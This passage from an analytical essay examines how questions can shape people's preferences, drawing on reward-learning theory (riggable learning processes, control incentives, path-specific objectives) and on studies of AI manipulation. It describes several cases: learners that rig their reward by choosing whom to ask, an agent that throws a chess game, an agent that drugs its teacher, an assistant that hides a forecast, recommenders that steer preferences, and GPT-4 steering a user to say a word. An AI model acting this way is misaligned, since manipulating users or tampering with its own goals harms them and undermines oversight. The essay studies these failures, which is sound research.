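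One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. The students in the pricing experiment did something similar when they scaled their later prices to their first. In both cases, the consistency came partly from the person's own earlier answers, so a learner that treats consistent grades as a sign of a settled standard may be overconfident.

Researchers have since seen criteria drift in other settings. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had experts, ordinary users and language models write criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading the output. The criteria changed between the two stages, and the three groups' criteria became more alike at the second stage because they all referred to features of the output. In *Who's Keeping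 Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine scores that a language model had given to essays, résumés and other records. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a tool for writing scoring guides on the assumption that people will keep revising them.

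The convergence that Szymanski and colleagues found is compatible with all three readings. An answer that leaves out a food allergy could remind everyone of a concern they already had, or it could equally give them all the same new one. A better test would give two random groups different outputs for the same task, then swap the outputs. If people were discovering a standard they already had, the groups' criteria should become more alike after the swap. If the first outputs had created the standard, some of the difference should remain.

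### Changing the answer while the reward stays fixed

A question can change people's answers without changing the standard they judge by, as a leading question may do with a hiker in a hurry. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people expressed their preferences while trying to keep the underlying reward function the same. They wanted people's choices to fit the formula a learning algorithm assumes, so that the algorithm would infer the reward function more accurately.

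Participants first learned to play a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Every move subtracts 1 point, every coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. They then saw pairs of short paths and picked one from each pair.

One of two sensible ways to choose between paths is to compare the points earned so far, called the *partial return*. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On path A it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −3 + 2 = −1. On path B it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins, for a score of −3. Someone who compares partial returns will prefer A.

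Someone else might ask how far each path falls short of the best possible play, which is the path's *regret*. Going straight to the goal earns 50 − 6 = 44 points. After path B, the vehicle can still finish with 44, so B has a regret of 0. After path A, it is nine moves from the goal and can finish with only −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, so A has a regret of 4. If people value coins, moves and the goal identically and their choices follow the usual S-shaped formula, 88 percent of those who judge by partial return will pick A and about 98 percent of those who judge by regret will pick B.

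Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions, each meant to steer some participants toward choosing by partial return and others toward choosing by regret. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

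| Intervention | Choices moved towards partial return? | Choices moved towards regret? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the figure on the screen | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choosing in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | Slightly | No significant change |

The display experiment had about 40 people in each group and the others had 9 or 10, so the lack of an observed effect in the lower rows is weak evidence that there was none. The training in regret may have failed to carry over to a new game because it tired people out and because their choices were already fairly close to the regret formula. The learned reward functions mostly improved as well, meaning that an agent trained on them played nearly perfectly more often. But training people to use partial return made the learned reward function worse when they chose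 in the same game.

The wording of a question also had an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make people consider how each path had turned out, including luck. People's choices did not shift significantly in that direction, but they did move significantly closer to the regret formula.

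Perhaps the reworded questions were about different things, and people answered each one correctly. Even so, a person with a fixed view of what everything is worth can give opposite answers to two questions that a developer might think are interchangeable.

The researchers kept the reward function fixed by writing it themselves and teaching it to the participants before asking for any preferences, and how far the result extends depends on this. Because they knew what a coin was worth, they could tell whether a choice fitted partial return or regret. They did not measure whether training people to think in terms of regret also changed what they cared about outside the game.

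Raters comparing letters of condolence have no points table to follow. Suppose a developer changes the question from "Which letter is better?" to "Which letter is more comforting?", and raters begin to favour the warmer one. Perhaps they always valued warmth and the old wording led them to judge the grammar. The developer has then helped them express an existing preference more faithfully, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. But if a rater had never considered how warm such a letter should be, there was no fixed reward for the new wording to express. Asking the question then helps create the preference, so the failure to separate finding out from influencing is constitutive. The developer also has no earlier standard for measuring how far the question moved the rater.

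## How a learner can steer what it learns by choosing the question

A developer who chooses between asking "Which letter is better?" and "Which letter is more comforting?" partly chooses which letters win. Pollsters can also influence answers through their choice of wording. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a 2005 survey in which 51 percent of people thought the law should let doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44 percent thought it should let doctors help them with "committing suicide".

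A learner may gain a lot from getting one answer instead of another, because the answer becomes the goal it is scored on and some goals are easier to reach than others. A pollster usually has no such stake in the result. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discussed agents that manipulate the process by which they acquire their values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) built a general theory for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. It mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and benefits when the user enters it correctly. That algorithm has an incentive to reveal the password while asking for it.

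### A child asks a parent

In the theory's main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who concludes "banker" will score 10, and one who concludes "doctor" will score 1.

A *history* is the record of an agent's actions and what it observed after each one. Here a history is one question and one answer, so there are four possible histories. A *learning process*, written ρ, is a rule that gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right reward function, for every complete history h. The child's rule assigns probability 1 to banking after the answer "banker" and to medicine after the answer "doctor", whichever parent spoke.

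This definition is so permissive that it covers an agent that writes "banker" on the ground, reads it, and treats it as an instruction. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose two conditions that a good learning process should meet.

Both conditions refer to the *environment*, μ, which determines how the world responds to the agent's actions. For the child there are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers that the mother and father would give. The child doesn't know which one it is in, but has a prior, ξ, that assigns each a probability.

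A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment. There must be some rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = the sum over all μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The last factor is how likely an environment is, given the history. The agent's actions can affect it by bringing in evidence, but they can't affect which goal is right in a given environment.

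A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the conclusion it should expect to reach. Let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them after history h. Then

the sum over all h of P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

must be the same for every policy π, and this must remain true at every later point in the history. If it isn't, the process is *riggable*. With only two goals, we can simply check whether the child's chance of concluding "banker" depends on which parent it asks.

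*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the theory, illustrates the idea with a coin that has already landed but nobody has seen. Heads means one goal and tails means another. Looking will make the agent certain of one goal, but each is equally likely beforehand, so the expected conclusion is half and half whether or not the agent looks. If the agent turns the coin to heads, the expected conclusion is certain to be heads. A process that allows only looking is unriggable, and one that also allows turning the coin is riggable.

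Whether the child's process meets the two conditions depends on the prior.

Suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Whichever parent the child asks, it has an even chance of hearing either answer, and the answer reveals a fact about the family that was already true. The process is uninfluenceable, and every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Suppose instead that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent says "banker" in two of the four, so the child still has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks. The process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so banking must be the right goal in it. By the same reasoning,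 if the child hears "doctor" from the father, medicine must be the right goal in that environment, and no rule η can satisfy both requirements.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is then riggable, because the child can guarantee either career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother because banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives only 1. As Armstrong and colleagues note, this isn't really learning, since the child is choosing its own career.

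One formula covers all three cases. Let p be the probability that only the mother would say "banker", and q the probability that only the father would. Asking the mother instead of the father raises the chance of "banker" by p − q. The process is unriggable if p equals q, and uninfluenceable only if both are zero.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still do absurd things. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and the agent normally earns a point if its colour wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the colours, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins.

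Swapping the rewards reverses the goal after both heads and tails. These reversals cancel out on average, so "white wins" has an even chance of becoming the goal with or without the swap, and the agent can't push the expected conclusion either way. But it is much easier to lose a game of chess deliberately than to win one, so the agent does best to swap the rewards and throw the game.

Even so, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart gives the agent the same chance of making each observation and the same average reward function after every history, so the best policy is the same. However, it may need a different, larger set of possible environments.

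An uninfluenceable counterpart may also need some strange goals. In the case with four equally likely combinations, one such counterpart keeps the same environments but changes the right reward function in each. If both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical one. If the parents would disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell whether the father would agree, and the average of the reward functions for those two possibilities is exactly the banking reward.

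*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* offers a more natural counterpart, in which a ghost with an opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but is now learning a fact, the ghost's opinion, that doesn't depend on which parent it asks.

The difference between the two versions matters once the child learns something new. Suppose it finds the mother's diary and learns that she is 90 percent likely to say "banker", while the father's chance stays at 50 percent. Asking the mother instead of the father now raises the child's chance of becoming a banker by 40 points, so the process has become riggable. If the child had found the ghost's diary, the odds would have shifted equally for both parents. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore depends on a balance of probabilities,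 which new information will usually upset.

The chess player's uninfluenceable counterpart has the same best policy, which is to swap the rewards and lose, so the equivalence doesn't make the chess player behave any better.

### Paying to push the conclusion

If the learning process is riggable, an agent may even accept a certain loss under every goal it might have. In the example of the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother could carry a 1-point penalty under either goal.

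| | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father would score one point higher under either goal. This is because the choice of parent also determines the goal. Asking the mother makes banking the goal, for a score of 9, while asking the father makes medicine the goal, for a score of 1.

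Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions produces a loss like this, where the agent's best policy is at some point certain to score lower than another policy by every reward function the agent might learn. A *relabelling* replaces each reward function with another while preserving mixtures, so that an equal mixture of two old reward functions becomes an equal mixture of their replacements. Riggable processes allow such a loss because, whenever an action can shift the expected conclusion, the agent gains more from the shift than it loses by causing it under some possible rewards.

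A riggable learner won't always waste points. If both careers earned the same reward and asking either parent carried the same penalty, the child would have no reason to favour one. But only the rewards would be preventing the loss, so a developer could cause it by changing them, without changing the learning process.

### The child on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the example on a grid of twelve squares. The learner starts with its father one step west and its mother two steps east. A pile of money one step north of the start is worth 10 if the goal is banking, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 if the goal is medicine. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The learner treats the answer of the first parent it asks as final, and if it asks neither, its goal remains an equal mixture of banking and medicine.

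They compared this ordinary learner with a *counterfactual learner*, whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. They treated the mother's answer as correct and trained both learners by trial and error, repeating the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the learner knows at the start | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
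| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but on either answer | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

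In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what its mother will say, but it still walks to her and back because banking becomes its goal only after it hears her say so. If it went straight to the money, its goal would still be an equal mixture, and it would expect only ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The pointless question leaves it 0.4 worse off than the counterfactual learner.

In the second row, the learner knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither. Asking its father would commit it to a goal worth at most 1, for a score of 0.7 after three steps. If it doesn't ask, half its goal stays on banking and it expects to score 4.9. The correct goal is medicine, so the money is actually worth nothing and the step subtracts 0.1 from its score.

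*Learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar problem with two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. An AI must find out from them whether people prefer cake or death. It plans to work out which guard is honest and, once sure, take that guard's answer as the truth. But if the AI is nearly sure that the honest answer is "cake", and "death" would be easier to deliver, it does better to stop investigating before it becomes certain. Asking one guard at random and believing the answer counts as proper learning under the theory, even though that guard may be the liar. The two conditions require an agent's conclusion to come from facts it can't control, so a process can meet them while learning from the wrong facts.

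The third row of the table shows this on the grid. The process is unriggable, but the learner asks its father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the learner then collects something that is worthless according to its mother's answer. Its true average is ¼ × 9.7 + ¼ × 0.7 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45, less than half of what the learner expects.

The grid is tiny and was built to bring out these failures, so the results illustrate the theory but can't show how often larger systems would fail in these ways.

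### The envelope

The counterfactual learner is an example of a general repair. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can become uninfluenceable if its developers fix a default policy π in advance and define the right goal as the one the original process would have reached under that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = the sum over all h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

On the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Whoever chooses the default policy therefore chooses whose answer counts. The learner's actual actions can help it work out what its mother would say, but they can't change her answer.

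They illustrate the repair with an agent instructed to maximize the reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change what was written then. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what someone *would have* written an hour from now had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

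The repair conflicts with developers' reasonable wish to correct a system after they notice a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### No parent changes their mind

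In all the parent examples, the child's question determines which parent's opinion counts without changing either opinion. Anyone who notices this can send the child to the other parent. If the question about the sea has changed a traveller's preference, there is no such remedy, because nobody still holds the old preference.

The theory can represent a traveller who would answer "coast" to one question and "mountains" to another. But it represents this person in the same way as two parents who disagree. It has a symbol for what the agent observes and a symbol for what the agent concludes, but none for the evaluator's standard before and after the question. Carroll and colleagues add one. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate things, and

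T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The converted traveller's situation is ambiguous in this sense, since the coast trip is best under one preference and the mountain trip under the other. The parents' disagreement is ambiguous too, but only because there are two people.

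The word "uninfluenceable" can also mislead, because a process that prevents an agent from changing its goal may do nothing to protect the person teaching it. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an agent whose reward function is always how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the agent has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

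Even an assistant with the right goal may interfere with someone to learn about them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares a person's fixed reward function, which only the person knows at first. The paper proves that if the person always picks the option with the highest immediate reward, the assistant may sometimes do best by hiding information from them. For example, suppose a forecast predicts sun on the coast and storms in the mountains. Everyone who sees it chooses the coast, so the assistant learns nothing about their tastes. If it hides the forecast, it can learn about their tastes from their choices.

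This reason for hiding information disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly. But that may not help with people who have no preference until somebody asks.

### Two questions about one holiday

We can still apply Armstrong and colleagues' definitions to the travel service, as long as we remember what they leave out. The service's learning process takes each user's answer as that user's goal. Its question about the sea converts one in five mountain-lovers, so 60 percent of users say "coast". Suppose it also has a mirror-image question that mentions waking up to snowy peaks and converts one in five coast-lovers, so 40 percent say "coast".

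By symmetry, each question gives the service 0.61 bit of information about what a user preferred beforehand, so the service can't justify its choice by claiming that one question is more informative. The process is riggable because the expected conclusion depends on which question the service asks.

The calculation is the same as for the parents. Out of 100 users, 40 say "coast" to either question and 40 say "mountains" to either. The other 20 say "coast" after hearing about the sea and "mountains" after hearing about the peaks. Nobody does the opposite, so p − q is 0.2. A service that chooses its question by the resulting score will always mention the sea.

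Now suppose the developers have the service choose its question for each user by tossing a coin. Of 100 users, 50 hear about the sea. About 25 of those preferred the mountains, and 5 of them switch to the coast. The other 50 hear about the peaks, and 5 of the 25 who preferred the coast switch to the mountains. Half the users still say "coast", just as they would have if the service had asked a harmless question, but one user in ten has switched.

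| How the service asks | Users who say "coast" | Score by preferences at the time of the trip | Score by earlier preferences | Users changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the sea | 60% | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1 in 10 |
| Mentions the peaks | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 | 1 in 10 |
| Tosses a coin between them | 50% | 5.5 | 4.95 | 1 in 10 |
| Asks the harmless question | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | None |

If the service books what people ask for, the coin toss and the harmless question produce the same answers overall, and they score the same when we judge the trips by people's preferences at the time of the trip. They differ only when we judge the trips by people's earlier preferences. By that measure, the coin toss does slightly worse than asking nothing and sending everyone to the coast, which scores 5.0.

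In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared being uninfluenceable to having no effect on any individual, and being unriggable to having no effect on average. A drug that raises blood pressure by 10 points in half its patients and lowers it by 10 in the other half has no average effect, even though it affects every patient.

Even the average stays balanced only while the service has no information about the user. Suppose someone's past bookings make it 90 percent likely that they prefer the mountains. Without asking, the service gives "coast" a 10 percent chance. Mentioning the sea raises the chance that the user will say "coast" to 28 percent, and mentioning the peaks lowers it to 8 percent, so choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives an average of 18 percent. The toss favours the coast because there are more mountain-lovers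 to sway. To keep the average at 10 percent, the service would have to mention the sea to such users only one time in ten. The mother's diary upset the balance in a similar way in the child's case.

Pew Research Center explains that shuffling survey questions spreads the effect of earlier questions randomly but doesn't remove it.

Greenberg, Huff and colleagues (2021), in *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions*, could observe framing effects in individuals because their 2019 survey of 1,100 American adults accidentally asked each person the same question twice. The question was whether small businesses should be able to refuse to serve gay and lesbian people on religious grounds. It appeared once among questions about LGBTQ issues and once among questions about refusing to serve other groups, such as Muslims and African Americans. Both sets were in random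 order.

In the first set 38 percent were in favour, compared with 30 percent in the second. Randomizing the order within each set evened out the effects of the questions in that set, but it couldn't remove the difference between the sets. When the question came first in its set, before the others could affect it, the results were much closer, at 42 and 40 percent. Greenberg and colleagues suggest these may be the least biased estimates.

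Many more people also changed their answers than the difference of 8 points suggests. Only 21 percent were in favour both times, while 17 percent were in favour only the first time and 9 percent only the second. Some may have answered carelessly, and the two sets offered different response options, so not every changed answer reflects a change of view. Opposite changes can cancel out for a pollster who needs only a national figure, but a service that books a trip for one traveller depends on that traveller's answer alone.

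## Whether the asker's intent draws the line

A travel agent who mentions waking up to the sound of the sea may want to make a dull question vivid, or may want to sell leftover coast trips. Many people would forgive the first motive and object to the second, even if the question changed the traveller's mind in the same way. On what we can call the *intent view*, a question is benign if it shifts someone's standard of judgment as a side effect, and manipulative if it is asked in order to cause that shift.

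The view that intent draws the line is appealing in cases where nobody can find out what a person wants without changing it. A waiter may have to mention oak to learn how a drinker feels about it, but the waiter's purpose can still be to learn. The view is harder to apply to a travel service run by a computer program, because it is unclear what a program's reason for asking would be.

### Incentives in a diagram

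One way to make the view exact is to ask what a system gains from changing people, which depends on how its developers score it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to do this. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its score, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

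Their example is a system that picks posts for a user and scores a point for every click. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. A *control incentive* on the opinions exists if the system's score would change when its decision affected the opinions differently but everything else stayed the same. Write U for the score, and U(X_d) for the score if a variable X took the value it would have had under decision d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every best policy, some d gives

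E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. The diagram shows what affects what but not how strongly, so it can establish only that the incentive is possible.

Suppose the travel service always books what the user asks for, and its developers score each trip by the user's preferences at the time of the trip. The question affects those preferences, which affect the score, so there is a control incentive. It favours the question about the sea, which scores 6.4, over the harmless one, which scores 5.5.

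Even when trips are scored by users' earlier preferences, people answer from their current ones, so the question still affects their preferences and, through them, the answer, the booking and the score. But the service now does better by leaving preferences alone, because converting users makes their answers a worse guide to what they used to want and lowers the score from 5.5 to 5.4. A path from the question through the person's standard to the score is not enough to show manipulation, because nearly every question has one if somebody uses the answer.

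### What an agent intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking what an agent would do if some result of its action were already assured. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb will also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were. By their definition, he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

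Their definition compares an action a with a *reference set* of alternatives. The agent intends to affect some outcomes by doing a if they belong to a set O for which

expected utility of a ≤ the highest expected utility of any alternative, with O fixed as it would be under a,

and no smaller part of O would be enough. In other words, once the agent has O for free, it no longer has a reason to prefer a.

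Suppose the travel service's only alternative to mentioning the sea is to ask nothing. The table shows what asking nothing would score if it still produced some of the question's results. "The answers" means the same 60 percent "coast" and 40 percent "mountains" as before, but nobody's preference changes.

| What the service gets for free if it asks nothing | Score by preferences at the time of the trip | Score by earlier preferences |
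| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The conversions | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The answers | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| *For comparison: mentioning the sea* | *6.4* | *5.4* |

If the service is scored on people's earlier preferences, then giving it their answers without its having to ask would make asking nothing as good as mentioning the sea. The service therefore intends to get the answers, and the conversions are a side effect, so the intent view calls the question benign. If the service is scored on preferences at the time of the trip, asking nothing is as good only when the service is given both the answers and the conversions, so it intends both to learn what people want and to change it.

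The verdict changes again if the service could have asked the harmless question instead. When preferences at the time of the trip determine the score, the harmless question would also score 6.4 if it converted the same people, so the conversions are now the service's whole reason for mentioning the sea. The service asks the same question and earns the same score whether or not the harmless one is available, but its intention depends on which alternatives we compare the question with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about this reference set. Here the harmless question seems the better comparison whenever the service could have asked it, because the dispute is about why the service chose this wording over another.

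In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) correct a fault in the part of this theory that deals with particular outcomes. Suppose a video app scores best when its user falls asleep with a video running, which the app can't bring about. By the older definition, the app intends this outcome because no other outcome scores higher. Under the corrected definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its score, which is the same condition as for control incentives.

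They also propose a test of intention that doesn't require knowing an agent's beliefs or goals. The tester guarantees an outcome regardless of what the agent does, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model asked them to guess a long yellow fruit. When the user's message already mentioned a banana, the model dropped the riddle and agreed that a banana was a great choice. When the message mentioned an apple instead, the model kept hinting at a banana. The model used the riddle's question to make the user say a word, not to find anything out.

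The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the danger of the request more obvious, but someone applying the test naively would conclude that the model had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make C-4. A change in behaviour is good evidence of intention only if the tester has changed nothing else that matters to the agent.

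### Taking influence out of the score

If influence is objectionable only when it is the reason for an action, developers could try to remove the reason. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system that picks posts for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, and not for actual clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this idea. They score an action only through paths that avoid some part of the world, such as a person's preferences. Let Z be the preferences, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. An ordinary objective uses the score U(a, Z_a), where the preferences respond to the action. A *path-specific objective* uses

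U(a, Z_ā),

which is what the action would score if the preferences developed as they would have under the default. (Choosing the default raises problems of its own, because people's preferences also change without the system.)

Farquhar and colleagues recommend removing a system's incentive to influence a *delicate* state, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They suggest political beliefs as a possible example, and few people would trust a developer to write down which beliefs users should have. But removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is easy to manipulate but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

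One demonstration of path-specific objectives uses an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects no points from the short path and takes the long one. If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them.

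A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example about changing readers' opinions. A website shows a reader up to five posts in a row, and the reader leaves after not clicking on one. Readers click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas 40 percent of the time, but those who do change their opinion of pandas and click on all the rest. Five cat posts therefore get about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. If the system ignores its effect on opinions, it estimates 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and shows the cat posts instead.

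### Influence without an incentive

A system with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence people, but it doesn't try to avoid influencing them either. Suppose the travel service's developers score both questions by the preferences users would have after the harmless one. The scores then ignore conversions, so the harmless question and the question about the sea both score 5.5. Now suppose that 4 percent of users ignore the harmless question because it is dull, and the service sends them to the coast by default, while everyone answers the livelier question about the sea. The harmless question now scores 0.96 × 5.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 5.48 and the other still scores 5.5, so the service asks about the sea. It converts one user in ten as a side effect, the same share as when it gained from converting them.

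Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with ten kinds of users and ten kinds of articles, which assumed that seeing a topic makes users more interested in it. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without making recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. The simulation shows that preferences can drift when no system has an incentive to move them. Because it assumes how exposure affects interest, it can't show how fast real people's preferences would change.

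When a question creates a preference, that preference is extremely unstable. A hiker who has never thought about width may form a different preference in response to each wording, whatever the asker's reason for choosing it. The hiker also has no earlier preference that the asker could leave unchanged, only those that other questions would have created.

Armstrong and Gorman describe the more troubling possibility that a system may systematically steer a variable without any incentive to steer it. Their example is a mobile game whose matching system chooses an opponent for each new player and is scored on what the player then buys. A longsword and a more expensive mace are equally good weapons. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent wielding a mace learns how to use a mace but also comes to overrate it, and then buys one.

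The developers want to remove the system's incentive to make players overrate the mace, so they have it predict what each player would buy with their original opinion of the weapons but with whatever skills they have learned. But in the system's data, the skill and the inflated opinion always appear together, so either explains the purchases equally well. If the system attributes the purchases to skill, it will predict that a player with the original opinion would still buy the mace. It will keep choosing opponents with maces, and players will go on overrating the weapon as reliably as before.

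The repair works if players learn the same skill from either opponent, for example because both weapons are swords. Data on players who learned to use a mace without overrating it would also help. But a question often informs someone and changes what they care about at the same time. Travellers who are asked the question about the sea may learn what a coast trip is like and also start to want one, and a system that has data only on their bookings will have difficulty separating the two effects.

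The framework's developers agreed in reply that a system may influence something it has no control incentive over. They now use the term "instrumental" control incentive to make clear that it covers only influence that serves as a means to a higher score. The new name doesn't solve Armstrong and Gorman's problem, since the matching system behaves as if its aim were to make players overrate the mace.

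### A survey that isn't a survey

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things that definitions of manipulation tend to rely on. A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Its influence is *covert* to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The fourth is whether the influence causes *harm*.

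Incentive and intent do not always occur together, because a badly trained system may never discover a manipulation that would benefit it, while another may find one through random exploration. The table applies all four ideas to some difficult cases. When the asker is a person, "incentive" means the asker gains from the change.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
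| A push poll | Yes | Yes | High | Likely |
| Motivational interviewing | Yes | Yes | Usually low | Usually none |
| A leading question in good faith | Not necessarily | No | High, if nobody notices the slant | Varies |
| A question that training selected for its influence | Yes | Disputed | High | Varies |

A *push poll* is a persuasion call posing as a survey. The caller might ask, "Would you be more or less likely to vote for Jones if you knew she had been investigated for fraud?" The campaign wants the voter to hear the accusation. It typically calls a great many people, asks very few questions and never analyses the answers. The intent view seems right about this case. The campaign would still call if somebody threw all the answers away, but it would have no reason to call if every voter had already heard the accusation.

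Campaigns also ask small samples of voters the same kind of question to learn which criticisms are effective. A voter in such a test may hear the same words as one who receives a push poll, and change in the same way. The intent view separates the two practices, as pollsters do.

But suppose the caller had said, "I work for Jones's opponent, and I'd like to tell you why you shouldn't vote for her." The aim is the same, yet this is ordinary campaigning if the accusation is true and fairly put. The push poll is objectionable because the campaign hides its aim behind a request for the voter's opinion.

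The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a counselling method, originally for people with drinking problems. A counsellor might ask, "What would be good about drinking less?" and then respond in a way that encourages the client to say more. The counsellor learns from the answers, but also asks because people who state their own reasons for change may become more committed to it. The counsellor would have much less reason to ask if the client were certain to become committed anyway.

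On the intent view, this is manipulation. That seems wrong, at least for a client who came for help drinking less and knows that this is the purpose of the sessions. The question also appeals to the client's own reasons, which the client can examine and reject. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make a similar point about people who ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, not manipulated.

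But openness is a matter of degree. A client may know that the counsellor hopes they will drink less, but not notice that the counsellor dwells on everything they say in favour of change and passes quickly over the rest. Carroll, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say in general what a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert.

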